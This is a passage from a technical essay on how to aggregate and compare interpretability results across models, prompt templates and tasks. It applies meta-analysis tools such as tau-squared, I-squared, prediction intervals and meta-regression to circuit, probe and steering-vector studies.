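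Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work, and they base their main comparisons on Gemma. If they are right, averaging the two models' results would mix a valid test with an invalid one. They also advise against combining their metrics into a single score, because the metrics have different scales and amounts of noise, and any weights would be arbitrary.

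### Missing results and Simpson's paradox

When methods are tested on different mixes of models, the pooled ranking can contradict the ranking on every single model. In this made-up example, each method completes 100 tasks:

| | Small model | Large model | All 100 tasks | Mean of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.90 (20 tasks) | 0.60 (80 tasks) | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Method B | 0.85 (80 tasks) | 0.50 (20 tasks) | 0.78 | 0.675 |

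Method A scores higher than method B on both models but has a lower pooled score. A's pooled score is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66, while B's is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78. This is Simpson's paradox, and it happens here because both methods do worse on the large model, which accounts for 80% of A's tasks but only 20% of B's.

Giving both models equal weight puts A ahead again. A method that wins in every group also wins on average when both averages use the same group weights. The two methods may still have been tested on different tasks within each model, so the safest comparison uses only tasks with results for both.

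The same problem can arise in *MIB*, because some methods can't run on the larger models. One of them is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which learns which edges it can remove without changing the model's output. It has CMD scores for only three combinations, all on the two smallest models:

| CMD (lower is better) | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Mean of all available results |
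|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.087 (3 results) |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.095 (11 results) |

UGS has the better (lower) mean, although EAP-IG-activations matches or beats it wherever both have a score. UGS needs too much memory to run on Llama, so its mean leaves out the science questions on that model, which raise the mean for EAP-IG-activations.

Missing results also affect comparisons of newer methods. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on an open competition based on *MIB*. One entry removed edges whose scores changed sign when the team resampled the data. Its mean CPR was 1.74 on nine model-task combinations, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs on all 11. EAP-IG-inputs averages 1.68 on the same nine, which removes about two thirds of the lead. The remaining lead may partly reflect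 different test prompts, because the competition table's baseline scores match those from the original public test set. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

### Floors and ceilings

Even with complete results, raw scores are hard to average if the tasks have different ranges. A score needs a floor, which is what a simple method could achieve, and a ceiling, which is the best achievable result:

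> normalised score = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Suppose task 1 has a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 1.00, while task 2 has a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 0.70:

| | Task 1, raw / normalised | Task 2, raw / normalised | Mean, raw / normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method P | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.71 / 0.40 |
| Method Q | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.695 / 0.65 |

P has the higher raw mean, but Q covers more of the distance between its floor and ceiling. Garg (2026) calls this distance the headroom in *How High Is 0.6?* and applies the formula to probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from another model's activations. When a probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the activations represent the property, but the property may already be easy to predict from the input.

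One of Garg's tests uses scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. The probe predicts a quantity that depends on both how much a gene's activity varies between cells and how thoroughly the cells were sequenced. It explained 81% of the variance on one dataset and 57% on another. Sequencing depth alone explained 60% on the first and 13% on the second. After normalisation, the probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second, so the normalised results are much closer together than the raw scores.

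A good raw score can still be below the floor. Researchers trained a probe to read the state of an Othello board from the activations of a model that saw only the moves. It classified squares as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. Garg's floor, which used who placed each disc but ignored later flips, reached 80%. The moves fully determine the board, so the ceiling is 100% and the normalised score is (0.74 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. A different probe, which classified squares by whether the disc belonged to the current player, reached 99% against a floor of 81%. Averaging raw accuracies would count both probes as successes.

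The ceiling can also change between datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity needed to weight the studies correctly. On a new kind of data, the best achievable score fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower probe score doesn't by itself show that the model failed.

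Normalising requires a floor, which depends on the simple inputs a researcher chooses, and a ceiling, which is often unknown. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for most of the language model probes, which can make the normalised score too low but not too high. Noise also has a large effect when the headroom is small. In the example of P and Q, an error of 0.01 in the raw score changes the normalised score by 0.02 on task 1 and by 0.10 on task 2. A researcher should probably leave a task with almost no headroom out of the average and say so.

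In *MIB*, CMD has a best value of 0 and a chance level near 0.75, while CPR has a floor of about 0.25 and no obvious ceiling. A CPR of 3.20 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits' preference for the right answer was more than three times the full model's, so they produce the behaviour well but match the model poorly.

### Steering methods on many models

Researchers first tested many steering methods on only a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three of these methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with ten examples, while a task vector is the activation at one layer on a prompt with five. Inserting either vector into the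 model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model do the task, such as naming a country's capital.

Da Silva and colleagues compared the resulting accuracy with what the same model achieved when it saw five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of that accuracy:

| | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
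| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These results are optimistic because they use the best settings found for each combination. They also have an upper reference point but no baseline. If a model is right 30% of the time without examples and 60% with five, a vector that does nothing would reach the 50% mark.

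The failures were partly systematic. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Further training after pretraining tended to improve results with function vectors but worsen them with task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architectures but found no clear pattern.

The third method, DoLa, compares the model's final prediction with that of an earlier layer, assuming that factual knowledge builds up gradually. Its developers had reported results only for the first Llama family. On a test of truthful answers, Da Silva and colleagues found that DoLa raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. Across all ten models, accuracy rose for two, stayed the same for five and fell for three, with an average change of −0.1 percentage points. The original success was real, but generalizing from it would be misleading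 because the model was unusual. The average of roughly zero would be just as misleading to someone who uses Llama 7B.

### Circuits across training and scale

The evidence for circuits is more encouraging. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia, a family of models with saved versions from throughout their training. They first worked out how Pythia-160M solves the indirect object task at the end of training. For each step of this algorithm, they measured how much of the effect came from the expected type of attention head:

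> importance of a step = effect of ablating the expected heads ÷ effect of ablating everything that could play the same part

They repeated this at many points in training and for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly determine the answer. The scores stayed stable even when individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160M, for example, one head that copied the correct name stopped doing so partway through training, and others took over. A list of heads from one version of the model would therefore become outdated, although a description of the algorithm would still hold.

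The circuits in the larger models used heads that detect repeated names, but the circuit in Pythia-160M did not. The difference between Pythia and GPT-2 small was bigger. In GPT-2 small, heads that suppress names already in the text hurt performance because they lower the correct name's score. In Pythia, these heads help because they lower the wrong name's score instead.

These results are compatible with those on steering. Tigges and colleagues asked whether models use similar steps, regardless of which heads carry them out. Steering with function and task vectors depends on finding the right layer, and the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Two models could therefore use the same algorithm and still need different steering settings. The studies also covered different models and tasks. Tigges and colleagues used a single model family and tested the algorithm's stability on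 only one task.

### Related models and small models

The Pythia models share their architecture and training data. This makes them well suited to studying the effect of size, because little else changes, but weak evidence about other families. If the results of any two models in a family have a correlation of ρ, then n models give as precise an average as a smaller number of independent ones:

> effective number of models = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

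With a correlation of 0.8, five related models count as about 1.2 independent models (5 ÷ 4.2). Adding more models from the same family cannot raise this number above 1.25. Random-effects models can separate variation between families from variation within them, but only if the data include several families.

A few models are weak evidence of generality, even if they are independent. A method that fails on 53% of all language models would still work on all four models in a random sample about 5% of the time. For a sample of 14 models, the corresponding failure rate is 19%. Real samples are not random, so the uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest.

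Researchers mostly choose models whose internals they can access and that they have enough compute to run. Da Silva and colleagues used only open models because steering requires access to a model's activations. Tigges and colleagues measured the task performance of Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, but left them out of the circuit search because it required too much compute. Mueller and colleagues excluded any method that took more than a week to run, and the largest language model in *MIB* has 8 billion parameters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates its method on *MIB* with only that model, so its results there don't measure differences between models.

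The choice of small models also limits the tasks. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that even small models can do, and they warn that harder ones may allow a greater variety of algorithms. Circuits could therefore look more consistent in the published evidence than they are in larger models doing harder tasks. Small models can also understate a result. In *SAEBench*, Pythia-160M may be too weak to show an advantage that Matryoshka SAEs have in a more capable model.

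## Measuring heterogeneity with the tools of meta-analysis

A circuit that does well on six templates may fail on a seventh, and a steering method that works on four models may fail on a fifth. The risk depends on how much the true scores differ between templates or models, apart from measurement noise. Medical statisticians have the same problem, because trials of the same treatment often give different results.

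Meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies and estimates how much the studies really differ. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviews of medical trials, describes two stages. Reviewers first calculate an effect and its standard error for each trial, then take a weighted average of the effects. For a circuit, each template corresponds to a trial and its prompts to the patients.

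Suppose researchers test a circuit on 100 prompts from each of six templates, and its faithfulness is 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. Each score has a standard error of 0.05, which is roughly how far it typically lies from the score that unlimited prompts from the same template would give. When faithfulness is a ratio of means, the standard error is approximately:

> standard error = (standard deviation of c − R × m) ÷ (√n × mean of m)

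Here c and m are the circuit's and the full model's logit differences on a prompt, R is the template's faithfulness, and n is the number of prompts. With a standard deviation of 1.75 logits and a mean m of 3.5, this gives 1.75 ÷ (10 × 3.5) = 0.05. Resampling the prompts, as Rai and colleagues did for their noise floor, would give a similar answer.

### One true score or many

A common-effect model assumes that the circuit has the same true faithfulness on every template, so the measured scores differ only by chance. A random-effects model assumes that the true scores also differ:

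> common effect: score = μ + noise
>
> random effects: score = μ + template effect + noise

In the second model, μ is the mean of the true scores, and their variance around it is tau-squared (τ²). Both models weight each template by the inverse of its variance:

> common-effect weight = 1 ÷ SE²
>
> random-effects weight = 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²)

If one template's score has a standard error of 0.05 and another's has 0.10, the common-effect model weights the first template four times as heavily as the second. With a tau-squared of 0.036, the random-effects model weights it only 1.2 times as heavily, because even a very precise score describes just one template.

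In the main example, all the standard errors are equal, so both models give a mean of 0.725. Under the common-effect model, the standard error of the mean is 0.05 ÷ √6 = 0.020, and the 95% confidence interval, 0.685 to 0.765, contains none of the six scores.

The same mistake occurs in medicine. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had not used a random-effects model. In 26 of them, the trials showed potentially moderate or large heterogeneity, and the reviewers had not justified their choice of model. Ignoring the heterogeneity makes the confidence interval too narrow and can suggest a common effect that doesn't exist.

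### Cochran's Q and tau-squared

Cochran's Q tests whether the scores differ by more than chance would produce. It compares each template's distance from the mean with the template's standard error:

> Q = sum of (score − weighted mean)² ÷ SE²

The squared distances in the example add up to 0.19375, so Q is 0.19375 ÷ 0.0025 = 77.5. If the true scores were all equal, Q would average 5, which is the number of templates minus one, and would exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time. Chance alone is therefore not a plausible explanation for the differences between the templates' scores.

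The test is less useful when Q is small. If the same six scores had standard errors of 0.15, Q would be 8.6, which is not statistically significant. Deeks and colleagues warn that the test often misses real heterogeneity when studies are few or small, and detects unimportant differences when there are many studies. They advise against using it to choose between common-effect and random-effects models.

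Tau-squared estimates the size of the differences. The six scores have a variance of 0.19375 ÷ 5 = 0.03875. Sampling noise accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025 of this, which leaves a tau-squared of 0.03625. Its square root, tau, is 0.19, so the true scores have a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. When the standard errors differ, the simplest estimator, by DerSimonian and Laird, uses Q and the common-effect weights w:

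> τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ (sum of w − sum of w² ÷ sum of w), or 0 if that is negative

With k = 6 templates, each with a weight of 400, this is 72.5 ÷ 2,000, again 0.03625. Deeks and colleagues note that other estimators perform better, and Cochrane's software now uses restricted maximum likelihood by default.

Six templates are too few to estimate tau precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.48, and using more prompts per template would hardly narrow it.

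The random-effects standard error of the mean includes tau-squared, so it is √((0.03625 + 0.0025) ÷ 6), or 0.080, four times the common-effect value. A t-distribution, which allows for the small number of templates, gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 0.52 to 0.93.

### I-squared is not a measure of spread

Tau is in the units of the score, so it is hard to compare across metrics, while Q depends on the number of studies. Julian Higgins and Simon Thompson introduced I-squared (I²) in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002) to avoid both problems:

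> I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q, or 0 if that is negative

For the six templates, I-squared is 72.5 ÷ 77.5, or 94%. When the standard errors are equal, it equals τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²), the estimated share of the variation between scores that is not sampling noise. Higgins, Thompson and colleagues presented it to doctors in *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses* as a way to assess how consistent results are across studies.

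I-squared can't show how much the true effects vary, though many readers think it does. *Basics of meta-analysis* (Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues) gives the example of a treatment with a mean effect of 50 points and an I-squared of 50%. The effect might range from 40 to 60 points across populations, or from 10 to 90.

I-squared also rises with the number of prompts, even if the templates stay the same. In this table, tau is 0.19 throughout:

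| Prompts per template | Standard error | I-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 99.9% |

I-squared can also be high when the differences hardly matter. If every gap between scores and every standard error in the example were a tenth as large, the six scores would run from 0.7025 to 0.7475, and I-squared would still be 94%. Tau would be 0.019, so the circuit would work about equally well on every template.

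Deeks and colleagues offer a rough guide in which an I-squared of 75% to 100% means considerable heterogeneity, but they intend it for randomised trials and warn that thresholds can mislead. The expense of recruiting patients limits the size of trials, whereas circuit researchers can use a program to fill each template with thousands of names and places. This can reduce the sampling error within each template enough to push I-squared close to 100%, even when the templates differ only slightly.

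### The prediction interval

A prediction interval estimates where the true score of a new template of the same kind would fall. It combines tau-squared with the uncertainty in the mean:

> prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE of the mean²)

Deeks and colleagues take t from a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For six templates, t is 2.57 and the interval is 0.725 ± 0.53, or 0.19 to 1.26. An older convention uses k − 2 degrees of freedom, which gives 0.15 to 1.30. The same six scores therefore support three very different intervals:

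| What the interval describes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Mean faithfulness on these six templates | 0.685 to 0.765 |
| Mean faithfulness over all templates of this kind | 0.52 to 0.93 |
| Faithfulness on one new template of this kind | 0.19 to 1.26 |

The first row is the common-effect interval. It is valid for these six templates even if their true scores differ, but it can't support a claim about other templates.

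Prediction intervals often change the conclusion in medicine. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) examined 479 meta-analyses with a statistically significant mean effect and some heterogeneity. In 72.4% of them, the prediction interval included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

Deeks and colleagues write that treatments rarely help one subgroup and harm another, which can be a reason to rely on the overall effect. This reason is weaker for steering vectors, because they often shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction on some prompts.

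*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes also reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies with a relevant benefit or harm. If the true scores in the example follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.725 and a standard deviation of 0.19, about 65% of new templates would have a faithfulness below 0.80, and about 12% would have one below 0.50. These proportions are easier to interpret than an interval that extends above 1, but they rely on the same assumptions and ignore the uncertainty in the mean and tau.

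A normal distribution fits poorly here because scores near 0.725 would be the most common, whereas the six scores form two groups with a gap between 0.60 and 0.85. Deeks and colleagues caution that prediction intervals depend strongly on normality and can be much too wide or too narrow when there are few studies. They encourage using these intervals with five or more studies, so six templates are close to the minimum.

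The 95% coverage is itself an average over meta-analyses. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even if a method achieves roughly the right average coverage. For example, a method's intervals could contain all of the true effects in nine out of ten meta-analyses and only half in the tenth. Its average coverage would be 95%, but a researcher with the tenth dataset would be badly misled.

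### Meta-regression

A wide prediction interval is a reason to look for what separates high scores from low ones. Meta-regression does this by predicting each study's effect from its characteristics. Suppose the three high-scoring templates use the name order BABA and the three low-scoring ones use ABBA. The group means are 0.90 and 0.55. Within each group, Q is 2.0, exactly what we would expect from chance with three templates, so the remaining tau-squared is zero. The share of heterogeneity that name order explains is:

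> R² = 1 − (τ² with the predictor ÷ τ² without it) = 1 − (0 ÷ 0.03625) = 100%

A reader would learn much more from the two group means than from the overall mean and its prediction interval.

However, there are only ten ways to divide six templates into two groups of three, and one of them puts the three highest scores together. A random label would therefore explain the scores this well one time in ten. Deeks and colleagues recommend at least ten studies for each characteristic in a meta-regression, and they trust only characteristics that researchers chose before seeing the results.

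### A meta-analysis of 126 software agents

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, applied these tools to AI agents that fix software. Each agent pairs a language model with a framework, the program that supplies its tools and workflow. Earlier studies had looked for signs of a successful attempt, such as few errors or a test after each change, but usually in one or a few frameworks. Ma and colleagues tested these signs on 64,380 attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in Python projects. The attempts came from 126 such pairs, called configurations, across 43 frameworks.

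Each configuration served as one study. Its effect size for a feature, such as the share of steps that produce an error, was a rank correlation:

> r = P(a failed attempt has the higher value) − P(a successful attempt has the higher value)

A positive r means that successful attempts tend to have lower values. Ma and colleagues calculated it for the 119 configurations with enough successes and failures:

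| Feature | Mean r | Configurations with positive / negative r | I-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | +0.320 | 111 / 4 | 91% |
| Share of steps that run tests | −0.036 | 29 / 55 | 76% |
| Error rate | +0.006 | 47 / 48 | 69% |
| Share of errors soon followed by another | +0.046 | 76 / 13 | 45% |

Attempts with fewer turns were more successful in nearly every configuration, although by different amounts. The configurations split almost evenly on whether attempts with a higher error rate were more or less successful. Yet I-squared is higher for the number of turns, so ranking features by I-squared would miss the most important disagreement, which is over the error rate.

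Ma and colleagues argue that counts of positive and negative effects do not depend on how precise the estimates are. But noise alone would make about half of the estimates positive if the error rate had no true effect in any configuration. The count and I-squared together are evidence that the configurations really disagree, because I-squared indicates more variation than chance would produce.

The disagreement is probably modest. A typical configuration made about 500 attempts and solved about half of them, so the standard error of r is roughly 0.05. With an I-squared of 69%, that implies a tau of about 0.08, and most true correlations for the error rate would lie between −0.15 and +0.16. The error rate is therefore a weak predictor in most configurations, whether the correlation is positive or negative.

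Ma and colleagues call a feature "universal" if I-squared is below 25% and "configuration-specific" if it is at least 75%. These labels depend on benchmark size. If the true effects stayed the same, I-squared for the error rate would be about 31% with 100 attempts per configuration and 90% with 2,000.

They then used meta-regression to compare how much of the heterogeneity the framework and the language model family each explained. For the number of turns, the framework explained 64% and the model family 10%. The framework has 43 categories, and a predictor with that many can explain a lot by chance, so they shuffled the framework labels 2,000 times. The shuffled labels explained 33% on average, with a 95th percentile of 45%. By this test, the framework explained more than chance for only 7 of the 13 features, including the number of turns but not the error rate.

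Even for those seven features, the framework may not be the cause. Ma and colleagues found that 36 of 44 frameworks appeared with only one family of language models, so the framework label usually determines the model family. They acknowledge that the meta-regression can't separate the two. They also compared frameworks that ran the same language model and found large differences in behaviour, but this comparison did not test whether the framework changes which behaviours predict success.

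The configurations are not independent studies either, because they all worked on the same 500 problems. An unusual problem can affect many of the correlations at once, which Q doesn't account for. Circuit studies that test several models on the same prompts also produce results that are not independent.

### One model for all the raw scores

Many medical reviewers have only the published averages for each trial, which is why they work in two stages. Interpretability researchers have the score of every prompt, so they can fit a single multilevel model to all of them:

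> score of a prompt = μ + template effect + prompt error

In this one-stage model, the template effects have variance τ² and the prompt errors have variance σ². Fitting it requires a score for each prompt, such as a steering effect or the gap c − m between circuit and model. The ratio of means has no suitable per-prompt version, so it still needs two stages or resampling.

The two approaches usually give similar estimates of heterogeneity. In *Quantifying inconsistency in one-stage individual participant data meta-analyses of treatment-covariate interactions*, McGuinness, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) simulated trials in which a treatment worked better for some patients than others. Across 14 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each, the average difference in I-squared between the two approaches was at most 1 percentage point, but the difference reached 19.4 points in individual datasets with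 small samples.

The one-stage model also shows how I-squared relates to the intraclass correlation (ICC). I-squared compares τ² with the sampling variance of template averages, while the ICC compares it with the variance of single prompts within a template. In the example, a standard error of 0.05 with 100 prompts corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 for a single prompt. The ICC is therefore 0.03625 ÷ (0.03625 + 0.25), or 13%, while I-squared is 94%. Most of the variation between single prompts occurs within templates, but averaging 100 prompts removes nearly all of that within-template variation.

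In *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recommend an ICC of this kind because it does not rise with sample size. For yes-or-no outcomes, they set the individual variance to π² ÷ 3 (about 3.29) on the log-odds scale. This approach would suit a score such as whether a circuit and the full model give the same answer.

The ICC is a ratio, although they call it an absolute measure. If single prompts varied twice as much, the ICC in the example would fall from 13% to 3.5%, even though the templates would differ as much as before. An ICC of 13% counts as low heterogeneity on the scale that Yang, Shi and colleagues adopt, while an I-squared of 94% counts as considerable in the Cochrane guide. The estimate of tau, 19 percentage points of faithfulness, is more informative than either label.

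### How many independent prompts?

Prompts from one template tend to have similar scores, so each additional prompt provides less new information than a prompt from a new template. The design effect measures this loss:

> design effect = 1 + (prompts per template − 1) × ICC
>
> effective number of prompts = total number of prompts ÷ design effect

With 10 templates of 100 prompts each and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 33 independent ones. Using 1,000 prompts per template would still give the equivalent of about 33, but using 100 templates of 10 prompts each would give about 270. The same calculation applies to related models from one family.

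Clustered standard errors make the correction without an estimate of the ICC. They add up the deviations from the overall mean within each template before squaring them:

> clustered SE = √(sum over templates of (sum of the template's deviations)²) ÷ total number of prompts

In the example, this standard error is √1,937.5 ÷ 600 = 0.073. Multiplying by √(6 ÷ 5), the usual correction for a small number of templates, raises it to 0.080. If we treated all 600 prompts as independent, the standard error would be only 0.022.

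The random-effects model also gave a standard error of 0.080, as did a simpler calculation that averages the results within each template and divides the standard deviation of the six averages by √6. When all templates have the same number of prompts, this calculation gives the right standard error without special software. With few templates, the confidence interval should still use a t-distribution.

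When two circuits are tested on the same templates, the estimated difference between them can be much more precise than the estimate of either circuit's average score. If the second circuit scores exactly 0.05 lower than the first on all six templates, the difference has no heterogeneity, even if both circuits' scores vary widely across templates. The analysis should therefore use the difference on each template instead of comparing two separate confidence intervals.

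### Templates crossed with models

When researchers test several models on the same prompts, the prompts are nested within templates, and both are crossed with the models. A crossed random-effects model has a term for each source of variation:

> score = μ + template + model + template × model + prompt + residual

The template term captures wordings that are hard for every model, and the model term captures models that do worse on every wording. The template × model term captures wordings that are hard only for some models. For example, name order affected Rai and colleagues' circuits in GPT-2 small but hardly affected those in Qwen2.5-7B.

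Suppose researchers test four models on 10 templates with 100 prompts each. With made-up variances, the uncertainty in the overall mean breaks down like this:

| Source | Variance | Divided by | Contribution to the variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.010 | 10 templates | 0.00100 |
| Model | 0.005 | 4 models | 0.00125 |
| Template × model | 0.020 | 40 combinations | 0.00050 |
| Prompt | 0.015 | 1,000 prompts | 0.00002 |
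| Residual | 0.050 | 4,000 scores | 0.00001 |

The contributions add up to about 0.0028, so the standard error is 0.053. Ten times as many prompts would leave it almost unchanged. Doubling the number of models would lower it to 0.044, and using 40 templates would lower it to 0.040.

This statistical model has several ICCs, depending on what two scores share. The variances add up to 0.100. Scores on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.010 ÷ 0.100 = 0.10 if they come from different language models. If they come from the same language model, they also share the model and template × model terms, and the correlation is 0.35. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which terms the ICC includes.

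Four models are too few to estimate the variance between models well. It is often better to treat them as four fixed cases and report each one. If we leave out the model term, the standard error falls to 0.039, but the average then applies only to those four models.

### Skewed scores

Meta-analysis usually assumes that effects are roughly normally distributed and that their standard errors are unrelated to the effects. Interpretability scores can violate both assumptions. If the best of the six templates scored 3.0 instead of 0.95 because the full model's mean logit difference was small, tau would rise from 0.19 to 0.96 and the prediction interval would run from −1.6 to 3.7, even with the other five templates unchanged.

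Scores with an upper limit cause a different problem, because a common-effect model gives too much weight to those near the limit. Suppose a circuit gives the same answer as the model on 99 of 100 prompts from one template and on 60 of 100 from another. The estimated standard errors are 0.010 and 0.049, because a proportion close to 1 has little room to vary. A common-effect model therefore gives the first template 24 times as much weight, which produces a mean agreement of 97%, compared with an unweighted mean of 80%. Adding tau-squared to both variances makes the weights nearly equal and largely removes the distortion.

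Some heterogeneity exists on only one scale. If a steering vector adds 1 to every logit difference, tau is zero in logits. But the probability of the target answer rises by 23 percentage points if it starts at 50%, and by only 3 points if it starts at 95%. Deeks and colleagues describe the same effect in medicine, where a constant odds ratio implies different changes in risk for patients with different starting risks. Researchers should therefore choose the scale based on what the score is for, before they look at tau, because picking the scale with the smallest tau would make a method look more consistent than it is.

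### Are templates a random sample?

The case for treating templates as a sample comes from psychology. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticised what he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers who tested people on lists of words treated the people as a random sample but the words as fixed. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs. A conventional analysis would test whether other people would probably read the same nouns faster than the same verbs. If the list happened to contain a few unusually difficult verbs, the result would hold for a thousand new readers but disappear with new words.

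Clark proposed that the statistical test should account for both samples. Let F₁ be the usual test statistic calculated across people and F₂ the one calculated across words. Clark's conservative combination is:

> min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) ÷ (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 20 and F₂ is 4, the result is 3.3. The result is always smaller than either statistic, so testing many people can't make up for weak evidence across words. Crossed random-effects models now serve the same purpose. In a circuit study, names and places correspond to the people in Clark's argument, and templates correspond to the words. Thousands of name combinations can show that a result holds for the chosen templates, but they provide little evidence about other wordings.

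One objection to using random-effects models here is that the templates weren't drawn at random. Researchers write a few sentences that suit the task, often by varying a single pattern. Random-effects models assume that the effects are exchangeable draws from a common distribution, so nothing we know in advance should lead us to expect a higher score on one template than on another. Panagiotopoulou, Binder and Evrenoglou (2026) argue in *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis* that this assumption can be too restrictive for observational studies, which differ in many systematic ways. They add that prediction intervals often become too wide to guide decisions.

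A prediction interval across templates may instead be too narrow. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates are similar to one another, so the variation between them is probably smaller than the variation across English sentences. The interval doesn't cover sentences from a different population, such as those with an added second mention of the indirect object, on which GPT-2 small was much less accurate.

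Treating the templates as fixed avoids the sampling assumption but limits the conclusion to the sentences tested. That limit is reasonable if only those sentences matter, as in a product that always uses the same six prompts. A paper that claims to explain how a model identifies indirect objects needs the random-effects interval and a description of how the researchers chose the templates. They could make the sampling assumption more realistic by collecting several hundred wordings and testing a random selection.

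If the templates clearly fall into different types, researchers can group them by their descriptions before seeing any scores. Panagiotopoulou and colleagues tried this with 58 studies that compared the IQ of children born very early with that of children born at full term. A language model read descriptions of three studies at a time and judged which of two was more similar to the third, and an algorithm used these judgements to group the studies into three clusters. Tau-squared was 0.11 for all the studies together and 0.06, 0.15 and 0.11 within the clusters. Only one cluster was more consistent than the full set, so studies with similar descriptions can still have quite different effects.

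## Which breakdowns a paper should report

Readers can calculate tau or a prediction interval only if a paper gives separate results for each template, feature or model. Interpretability researchers have no shared standard for publishing these results. Medical researchers have one, and several groups have proposed rules for machine learning, including some specific to circuits and SAE features.

### Rules for medical reviews

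PRISMA is a checklist of 27 items for systematic reviews, which collect and assess the studies on a question. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* replaced the version from 2009, and *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* describes what reviewers should report under each item. For variation between studies, they should give:

- the effect in each study and its precision, in a table even if there is also a plot
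- the precision of every pooled effect, with a measure of heterogeneity such as tau-squared, I-squared or a prediction interval
- for every subgroup analysis, the groups, the difference the reviewers expected and why, and whether they planned the analysis in advance
- the results of all these analyses, statistically significant or not, with the exact p-value for the difference between groups

The last rule guards against selective reporting, which is common. Studies of the problem found that between 11% and 22% of reviews left out at least one outcome the reviewers had planned to report.

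A review can follow PRISMA and still contain a poor analysis, so the Cochrane Handbook adds rules for the analysis. In it, Deeks and colleagues write that quoting an average at all may be misleading if effects differ in direction. The effects of steering vectors often do.

Cochrane also requires a formal test when reviewers compare subgroups. An effect that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Suppose a steering vector has a mean effect of 0.50 on questions about politics and 0.35 on questions about health, each with a standard error of 0.20. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between the two is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.28, so there is no good evidence that the vector works better on politics.

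A real difference between subgroups may be caused by something other than the trait used to define them. Deeks and colleagues give the example of bone marrow transplants between siblings. Success might appear to depend on the donor's age because siblings tend to be close in age, but the patient's age is probably what matters. Medical reviewers can't easily separate the two, because they work with whatever trials exist. Circuit researchers can write each template in both name orders and keep everything else the same, which makes their subgroup comparisons more trustworthy.

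### Proposals from machine learning

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with every trained model. The document describes the model's intended uses, the data and the metrics, and breaks the results down by relevant groups and conditions. One motivation was that commercial face recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, which people discovered only after the systems were in use.

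Mitchell and colleagues also ask for results on combinations of groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired were white and the Black people it hired were men, but the judges reasoned that because it hired both women and Black people, it could not be discriminating against Black women. Averages can hide a circuit's failures in the same way. If a circuit scores 95% on short ABBA and long BABA prompts, and 65% on long ABBA and short BABA prompts, it averages 80% for each name order and each length.

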